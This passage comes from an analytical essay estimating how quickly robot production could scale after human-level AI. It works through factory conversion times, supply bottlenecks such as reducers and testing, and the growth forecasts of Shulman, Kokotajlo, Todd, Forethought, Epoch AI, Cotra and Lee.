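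### A ten-month conversion, step by step

The time saved by faster thinking depends on how much of a conversion is thinking, which here means design, planning and programming. The example below uses an invented split to divide a ten-month conversion into four consecutive steps.

| Step | Months without AI | Thinking 10 times faster | Other steps modestly faster too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
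| Waiting for equipment | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Installation | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Testing | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **10** | **7.3** | **4.8** |
| **Speed-up** | | **1.4 times** | **2.1 times** |

If the thinking took no time, the conversion would still last seven months. In general, if thinking takes up a share *f* of the total time, speeding up the thinking alone can make the conversion at most 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as fast. For a fivefold speed-up, thinking would have to take up at least 80 percent of the original time.

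The last column assumes that equipment arrives 1.5 times as fast, that crews working around the clock install it twice as fast, and that testing takes a quarter less time. Together these changes roughly halve the total. To reach Kokotajlo's factor of five, the three physical steps would have to go about four times as fast, taking 1.7 months instead of seven.

Three months is also a short wait for equipment, since a custom-built automated line often takes more than a year. With a 12-month wait, the conversion would take 19 months without AI. The same speed-ups would reduce it to 10.8 months, including eight months of waiting for equipment.

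The example leaves out the ramp to full output. Adding a 12-month ramp to the original ten-month conversion gives 22 months, close to the wartime average for converted engine plants. If AI also halved the ramp, the 4.8-month conversion and the ramp together would take about 11 months, again about twice as fast.

### Measured gains so far

Companies have reported large time savings on some planning tasks. BMW said in 2025 that checking whether a new model would fit through its existing production lines used to take almost four weeks and now takes three days in a simulated factory, which is about nine times as fast. The company expected the simulations to cut its planning costs by up to 30 percent. That gain is much smaller because such checks are only one part of planning.

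Simulating a factory early does not necessarily make it open early. BMW opened a virtual version of its plant in Debrecen, Hungary, in March 2023, and the real plant began series production in late October 2025. The company may have had no reason to hurry, since the car was still in development. But builders and equipment makers spent most of those two and a half years on work that a simulation could not do.

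PepsiCo and Siemens reported in January 2026 that AI agents working in a simulated plant had helped raise throughput by 20 percent at the first site, and that the method was reducing capital spending by 10 to 15 percent. These are improvements to a working plant, so they are weak evidence of how long it takes to fill an empty one with new machines.

The best evidence on guided workers predates modern AI. In a Boeing test, trainees assembled a section of aircraft wing from 30 parts in 50 steps. Those following augmented-reality instructions took about a third less time than those using drawings, and many more beginners got it right the first time. An AI that could also see mistakes and answer questions should do better. But cutting the time by a third makes the task only 1.5 times as fast, far short of the five- to tenfold gain in productivity that Shulman suggests.

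Better management of existing plants might also add less than the comparison with Musk implies. In a companion series, *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder notes that an American plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant. He attributes roughly a third of that gap to problems AI could fix, such as poor management and a lack of skills. Closing that part of the gap across all plants would raise output by around 17 percent.

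### Waiting for machines

A reader who works in infrastructure objected to *AI 2027* in the comments on thezvi, a newsletter about AI, because "building things takes time, even if you've got an intellectual boost". Another reader thought that making the tools robots need to build more robots would be very hard even for a superintelligence.

Binder distinguishes the time it takes to build a machine from the time an order spends in a queue. Multi-year waits for aircraft, turbines and transformers come mostly from queues. AI could shorten the queue for machine tools by finding idle machines or helping the manufacturer expand, but the first robot makers to order hundreds of gear grinders would still have to wait.

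Designing the robot around existing machines might avoid much of this wait. An AI could go through the equipment in a region's transmission plants and phone factories, then choose gears and housings that those machines can make. People would find this tedious because each change to one part affects many others, but AI would be well suited to it. If this reduced the wait in the example from two months to half a month, the total would fall from 4.8 months to 3.3, making the conversion three times as fast as without AI.

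AI-directed labour could help in the same way. A company that can hire thousands of well-coached people doesn't need to wait a year for an automated assembly line, because those workers can build the robots by hand at simple benches. Binder makes a similar point about the wider economy, where cheap labour favours older methods that use more workers and less machinery. This may be the best use for the workers Shulman describes. But people can't grind gears to within a few micrometres by hand, so the shortage of precision machines would remain.

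If all 12 million robots in *AI 2027* had the six planetary reducers of Denain and Rivière's reference humanoid, building them would take 72 million reducers a year, 24 times what the world makes now. That is within the 10- to 30-fold rise that Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could produce by 2030, but the scenario allows about a year for that increase. The scenario's demand would be lower than 72 million, because some of its robots would be vehicles and construction machines that need few precision gears.

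### Tests that take calendar time

Some processes have a minimum duration. Binder's scenario removes all regulatory delay and assumes robot crews working day and night, but it still leaves time for concrete to harden and furnace linings to cure. A conversion avoids much of this waiting because it uses an existing building, but robot joints still have to pass endurance tests.

Testing more robot joints at once speeds up only some reliability tests. Running a thousand joints for 1,000 hours each gives a million hours of use, enough to find faults that occur at random. It would not reveal a crack that usually appears after 8,000 hours, because no joint would have run that long. Simulation can predict some of this wear if engineers already have good data on the materials, but a new alloy or lubricant would need physical tests.

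Parallel testing helps more when suppliers would otherwise wait for one another. If AI designed and tracked the variants, the suppliers could test ten bearing designs in each of ten reducer designs at the same time and keep the best combination. One round of three to six months could then replace three, though many of the parts made would never be used.

Companies could also accept robots that wear out sooner. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot that does the work of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. A manufacturer could therefore test joints for six weeks, check that few had failed, and start selling while longer tests continued. Sales could then start more than a year earlier than if the manufacturer waited for a 10,000-hour test to finish. But early failures would use up reducers as spare parts, which would be a serious problem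 while reducers were scarce.

### Learning from the robots already built

Factories also improve by making things, because some problems appear only at high volume. For example, if a fault affects one robot in 10,000, a plant that has built 500 will probably not have seen it.

Kokotajlo accepts that even a superintelligence would need this experience, but told Patel that it would learn more from each attempt. Todd's 20 percent learning rate gives a rough idea of the effect. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot as people do, the effect would be the same as having built ten times as many robots. That is 3.3 doublings, which would cut the cost by about half. This large gain would happen only once, and further reductions would still depend on building more robots.

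### Workers and permits

Lee agreed with Cotra that AI might be able to run a society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he doubted that people would put up with it, and hoped they wouldn't. His objection is weaker for a well-paid factory job that lasts a year or two than for a whole society. Warehouse workers have taken step-by-step instructions through headsets for decades, though many dislike the close control. *AI 2027* assumes that very high pay and company shares would attract enough people. Poor housing could still keep workers away, as it did at Willow Run.

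Permits matter less for conversions than for new plants, because an existing factory already has most of the permits it needs. The special zones in *AI 2027* would save more time on new power lines, mines and chemical works. When 80,000 Hours asked how much regulation and ordinary friction would slow things down, Kokotajlo answered "enormously" and said that was why the scenario allowed a whole year. He argued that the wartime record already includes such delays. But wartime governments could order companies to convert, so a robot boom in peacetime could face longer delays.

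## From robots built to the length of the lag

The five premises imply production of hundreds of millions of robots a year. The length of the lag then depends on how many years production takes to reach that level and how long factories would still need people afterwards.

### Years of growth to 100 million robots

If output starts at *N* robots a year and grows *g*-fold each year, it reaches 100 million a year after ln(100,000,000 ÷ *N*) ÷ ln *g* years. The table uses the growth rates of American wartime output of fighter planes (2.8-fold) and synthetic rubber (4.65-fold), and the tenfold rate that Kokotajlo suggested for humanoids. The first starting point is Denain and Rivière's estimate for 2025. The second annualizes Counterpoint's count for the third quarter of 2026, reported by DIGITIMES, to about 64,000 robots.

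| Yearly growth | Years from 16,000 a year (2025) | Years from 64,000 a year (third quarter of 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| 4.65-fold | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| 10-fold | 3.8 | 3.2 |

The newer figure shortens the wait by about as much time as has passed since 2025, so the date hardly changes. At 2.8-fold growth, the date in both columns is around the end of 2033.

Using a different count of humanoids would change the lag little. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 for the first half of 2026. Starting from the Chinese committee's 40,000 instead would shorten the lag by about nine months at 2.8-fold annual growth.

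Growth may already be slowing towards the fighter-plane rate. Counterpoint's figures rise from an average of 11,000 robots a quarter in the first half of 2026 to 16,000 in the third quarter, which is growth of about 2.7-fold a year. Denain and Rivière calculate that the 2022–2025 trend would lead to about 75 million humanoids a year in 2031, though they call this speculative. Growth of 2.7-fold a year would lead to about 8 million. One quarter is weak evidence, because a few large orders can shift it.

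A larger problem is that the wartime growth rates lasted only about four years. Four years of such growth would raise today's output to between 4 and 30 million robots a year. The wartime rates already include much of the benefit of conversion, since car companies built some of the fighters in converted plants.

### Why earlier AI means a longer wait

The sooner human-level AI arrives, the smaller the robot industry will be at that point. IDC expects ordinary demand to raise humanoid shipments from 18,000 in 2025 to more than 510,000 in 2030, almost doubling each year. The next table assumes that output doubles every year until human-level AI arrives and then grows at one of the faster rates.

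| Human-level AI arrives | Output at that point | Years to 100 million at 2.8-fold | At 4.65-fold | At 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 64,000 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| In 2 years | 256,000 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| In 4 years | about 1 million | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

At 2.8-fold growth, the lag gets about eight months longer for each year earlier that AI arrives. If AI came four years later, the industry would keep growing in the meantime, so it would reach the 100-million mark only a year and four months later. People who expect human-level AI very soon should therefore expect a longer lag than people who expect it in the 2030s, unless they also think early AI would speed up production more.

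### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Denain and Rivière's forecast for Epoch AI starts with a demand shock at the end of 2027, when they expect output to be about 200,000 humanoids a year. Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of full-speed expansion. They think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and they consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several rounds of factories open on schedule. Exceeding 15 million would take unusually good luck, especially with reducers, and probably robots with simple hands.

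If output kept growing at the pace each range implies, it would take seven to nine years after the shock to reach 100 million a year in the clearly achievable case, and five to six years in the plausible case. It would take a little over four years if output reached 15 million by the end of 2030.

The plausible range is 100 to 200 times below Todd's billion, partly because Todd allows up to five years and the forecast covers three. With two more years of the same growth, the range becomes 43 to 136 million, which is still 7 to 23 times below his figure.

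This forecast is lower than Todd's billion mainly because Todd uses the tonnage comparison. Both forecasts leave out AI management and robots that build robots, so those omissions can't explain the difference. Including either effect could still raise the lower forecast.

If AI management sped up only design and planning, making the whole expansion 1.4 times as fast, the plausible range for the end of 2030 would rise from 5–10 million to 18–48 million. If every step went twice as fast, three years would achieve as much as six, and the range would be 125–500 million. A speed-up of 1.3 to 1.6 times would be enough to reach a billion over Todd's five years, but it would have to last all five years and apply to the companies that make gear grinders and magnets as well as to the robot plants.

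Robots building robots would add much less by 2030. In the plausible case, factories would have made about 4 to 8 million humanoids since the shock, but a shortage of assembly workers would not be limiting output. Todd made the same point in a reply on the forum version of the essay. He expected little effect at first because so many people are available, apart from some gain from running everything around the clock. Moving from two shifts to three would raise output by at most half. Robot labour would matter more later, once companies struggled to hire enough people.

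### What the robots would have to do

Counterpoint Research finds that fewer than one in five new humanoids still go to manufacturing, warehousing and logistics. Its earlier report, *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72 percent of new robots in 2027. Reaching that share would require a very quick change, and growth in the third quarter came mainly from shops, theme parks and public spaces.

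Humanoids working in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people, according to an estimate cited by MERICS. At that pace, a robot running around the clock, seven days a week, would do the work of about two people with 40-hour jobs. Very roughly half a billion people work in manufacturing worldwide, so replacing them would take about 250 million such robots.

Whether 100 million robots a year is enough then depends on how long each one lasts. Todd assumes three years of continuous work, so steady output of 100 million a year would maintain 300 million robots, slightly more than needed. Kokotajlo suggests that the first useful robots might wear out after a year, in which case there would never be more than 100 million at work.

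Short robot lifetimes also slow growth, because more of each year's output goes to replacing worn-out ones. If output doubles every year, replacements take up an eighth of it when robots last three years and half of it when they last one year.

Repairs could use up parts in the same way. Todd allows a third of a robot's price each year for maintenance. A commenter on the forum version points out that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, 22 times the usual distance. The commenter suggests that upkeep might cost 220 percent of the purchase price a year. For a $10,000 robot, that is $22,000 a year, or about $2.50 an hour, still far below a factory wage in a rich country. Getting the parts would be harder than paying for them. If most of that sum went on joints, each working robot would need as many replacement joints every year as it takes to build one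 or two new robots.

Factories also depend on work done elsewhere. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and connecting cables in crawl spaces. He thinks robots could do 99 percent of the work at many of these sites and still need a person nearby for the rest. If a company needs material from a particular mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Lee supposes that chip plants have a similar problem, since they have probably automated most of their routine work already and need people on the night shift mainly to fix machines.

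If robots did 99 percent of every job, the present workforce could support 100 times the present output, so production could grow a great deal before the lag ended. The last 1 percent would hold back growth only if workers were in the wrong places or lacked the right skills, and AI could help with the skills by directing them.

### Robot factories that copy themselves

Forethought, a research organisation, divides the growth of physical production into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots take over the physical work and build more robot factories. In the third, microscopic machines build things at the scale of atoms. The lag ends during the second stage, so the third does not affect its length.

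Forethought estimates that the first stage raises physical output about tenfold. Individual workers become about twice as productive, organisations run about three times better, and office workers who switch to manual jobs double the manual workforce. Forethought doesn't say how many years this would take, but thinks it could in principle happen quite quickly, depending on regulation and how well people adapt.

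A tenfold gain looks too high on the evidence so far. Boeing's trainees worked about 1.5 times as fast with augmented-reality instructions, and Binder's figures imply a gain of about 17 percent from better management and skills. Combined with a doubled workforce, those gains would raise robot output about 3.5-fold. Whether the increase is tenfold or 3.5-fold, it would happen only once. At 2.8-fold annual growth, a tenfold increase would save a little over two years on the way to 100 million, and a 3.5-fold increase would save about 15 months.

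For the second stage, Forethought estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. It gets there in two ways:

- **Machines making machines.** American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Forethought writes billions, which must be a slip.) If they made only more factories, they would take about two years to double their capacity. Better management by AI could then cut this to a year or less.
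- **Robots paying for themselves.** A robot that works day and night, at twice the average worker's productivity, does $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would be expensive, which raises the estimate to one or two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers brings it back to about one.

The machine estimate is probably too optimistic for an economy without human labour, because it leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that would have to double along with the factories. Forethought's main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but the same appendix concludes with "a few years".

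If robot output doubled every year, it would grow more slowly than wartime fighter production did, and would take 3.3 years to go from 10 million robots a year to 100 million. But output from self-copying factories could keep growing after the old car plants and available workers run out, and its growth could speed up as the technology improves. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it took three doublings, output would go from 10 million robots a year to 80 million in three years, and to 640 million a year and a half later.

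Shulman expects this to happen much sooner. In the interview with Patel, he says that people directed by AI, working in the existing robot industry, converted car plants and some new facilities, could in less than a year build enough robots to outproduce human hands and feet. After that, the number of robots would double in months.

The first part of the claim is plausible only if the year starts after car plants have been converted and have ramped up production. Suppose two billion people do physical work and each robot replaces four of them, so 500 million robots are needed. Once car plants were making a billion robots a year, they could build that many in six months. But 500 million is nearly 8,000 times as many as the world now makes in a year, and Tesla expects conversion and ramp-up to take 20 to 23 months for a single line at Fremont.

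Shulman bases the doubling time on costs. A $50,000 robot that does several hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year pays for itself in months. Companies normally spread the cost of a factory over about ten years, but to double everything in one year, they would have to earn it back in one, which makes the capital cost about ten times as high. Shulman thinks that mass production, better designs and no longer paying for human thinking would cut costs by a similar factor, so the two effects would roughly cancel.

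If a robot's work is worth $300,000 a year and the whole $50,000 counts as capital cost, the payback time is two months with Shulman's tenfold saving. It is about seven months if costs fall only threefold, and 20 months if they don't fall at all. Shulman acknowledges that a short payback time doesn't mean companies can build the next factory that fast. Forethought moved away from its own five-month figure partly because it would require building new factories in weeks instead of the usual one to two years.

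### Where Cotra and Lee part

Cotra and Lee each forecast when AI could become self-sufficient, which Cotra defines as controlling enough factories, mines, power plants, chip plants and robots to keep growing if every human died. Self-sufficiency is harder to reach than the end of the lag because it covers everything that manufacturing depends on. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

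They disagree little about growth. Lee accepts that once companies are making good robots in volume, the further rise in output and fall in cost are "very predictable". His estimate of 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots is not very slow either. To reach 100 million a year in ten years, today's output would have to grow 2.1-fold a year, and it is now growing about 2.7-fold. The scale-up takes at most 20 of the 50 years in his median forecast.

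The main disagreement is whether a suitable robot body already exists. Cotra thinks today's humanoids are held back mostly by their software. If so, better AI would make the existing machines useful, so the growth in their production already counts. Lee doubts that they can match the human hand, with its many touch sensors and fine movements. He also worries about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. On this view, production of the right kind of robot has not started.

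Lee therefore rejects the assumption that AI can make robots useful, which all five premises depend on. Shulman's answer is better control software, which works only if software is the main problem.

One way to test this is to let a person control the robot, which removes the software problem. A commenter on Todd's essay describes videos of a remotely controlled robot that students built from about $30,000 of parts. It vacuums, makes coffee, empties a dishwasher and folds laundry. This supports Cotra's view of how much a fairly crude body can do, though the makers presumably chose tasks that suited it. The videos don't show whether the robot would last a year on a production line. Tesla's trouble making durable robot hands supports Lee on that point.

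Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had fitted machines with bigger knobs. Lee and Cotra still disagree about who will do the remaining work. Lee expects companies to keep choosing specialised machines that do 95 to 99 percent of a job and hiring people for the rest, because this is cheaper than using a humanoid. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do that part too. She also allows for a route without robots, in which a superintelligence develops tiny, partly biological machines, so her odds for robots alone should be somewhat lower than her overall odds.

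Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier. But he also wanted to see lower costs and easier repairs, and robots that dance at shows or collect data provide little evidence about either.

### The forecasts side by side

These forecasts measure different things, so the last column below is inferred from each author's assumptions. Shulman and Kokotajlo start from AI well beyond human level, so any time between human-level AI and superintelligence would add to their figures. For Lee, the table assumes that AI can do the necessary thinking within about ten years, which he said would not surprise him.

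| Author | Starting point | Main assumptions | Robots a year | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, in the interview with Patel | Superintelligence and today's car industry | AI directs human workers; costs fall about tenfold | 1 billion | Time to convert, plus 1–2 years |
| Kokotajlo, commenting on Todd | Superintelligence and 10,000 humanoids a year | AI runs every step; governments waive rules | 1 billion after about a year | Somewhat over 1 year |
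| Todd | Capable robots and 10,000 humanoids a year | Car plants convert at 50 percent efficiency, without AI help | 1 billion, perhaps in under 5 years | About 5 years or more |
| Forethought | AI that can do all thinking work | AI-directed labour, then robots that double about yearly | No figure; years to reach millions | Several years |
| Denain and Rivière | Demand shock at the end of 2027, with 200,000 humanoids a year | Human managers; no robots building robots | 5–10 million plausible by the end of 2030 | More than 5–6 years |
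| Cotra | Today's AI and robots | Software is the main obstacle; general-purpose robots do the remaining jobs | No figure | Probably under 10 years |
| Lee | No adequate robot body yet | Hands, repairs and scattered jobs keep people necessary | 100 million to 1 billion robots, 10–20 years after a working prototype | About 40 years |
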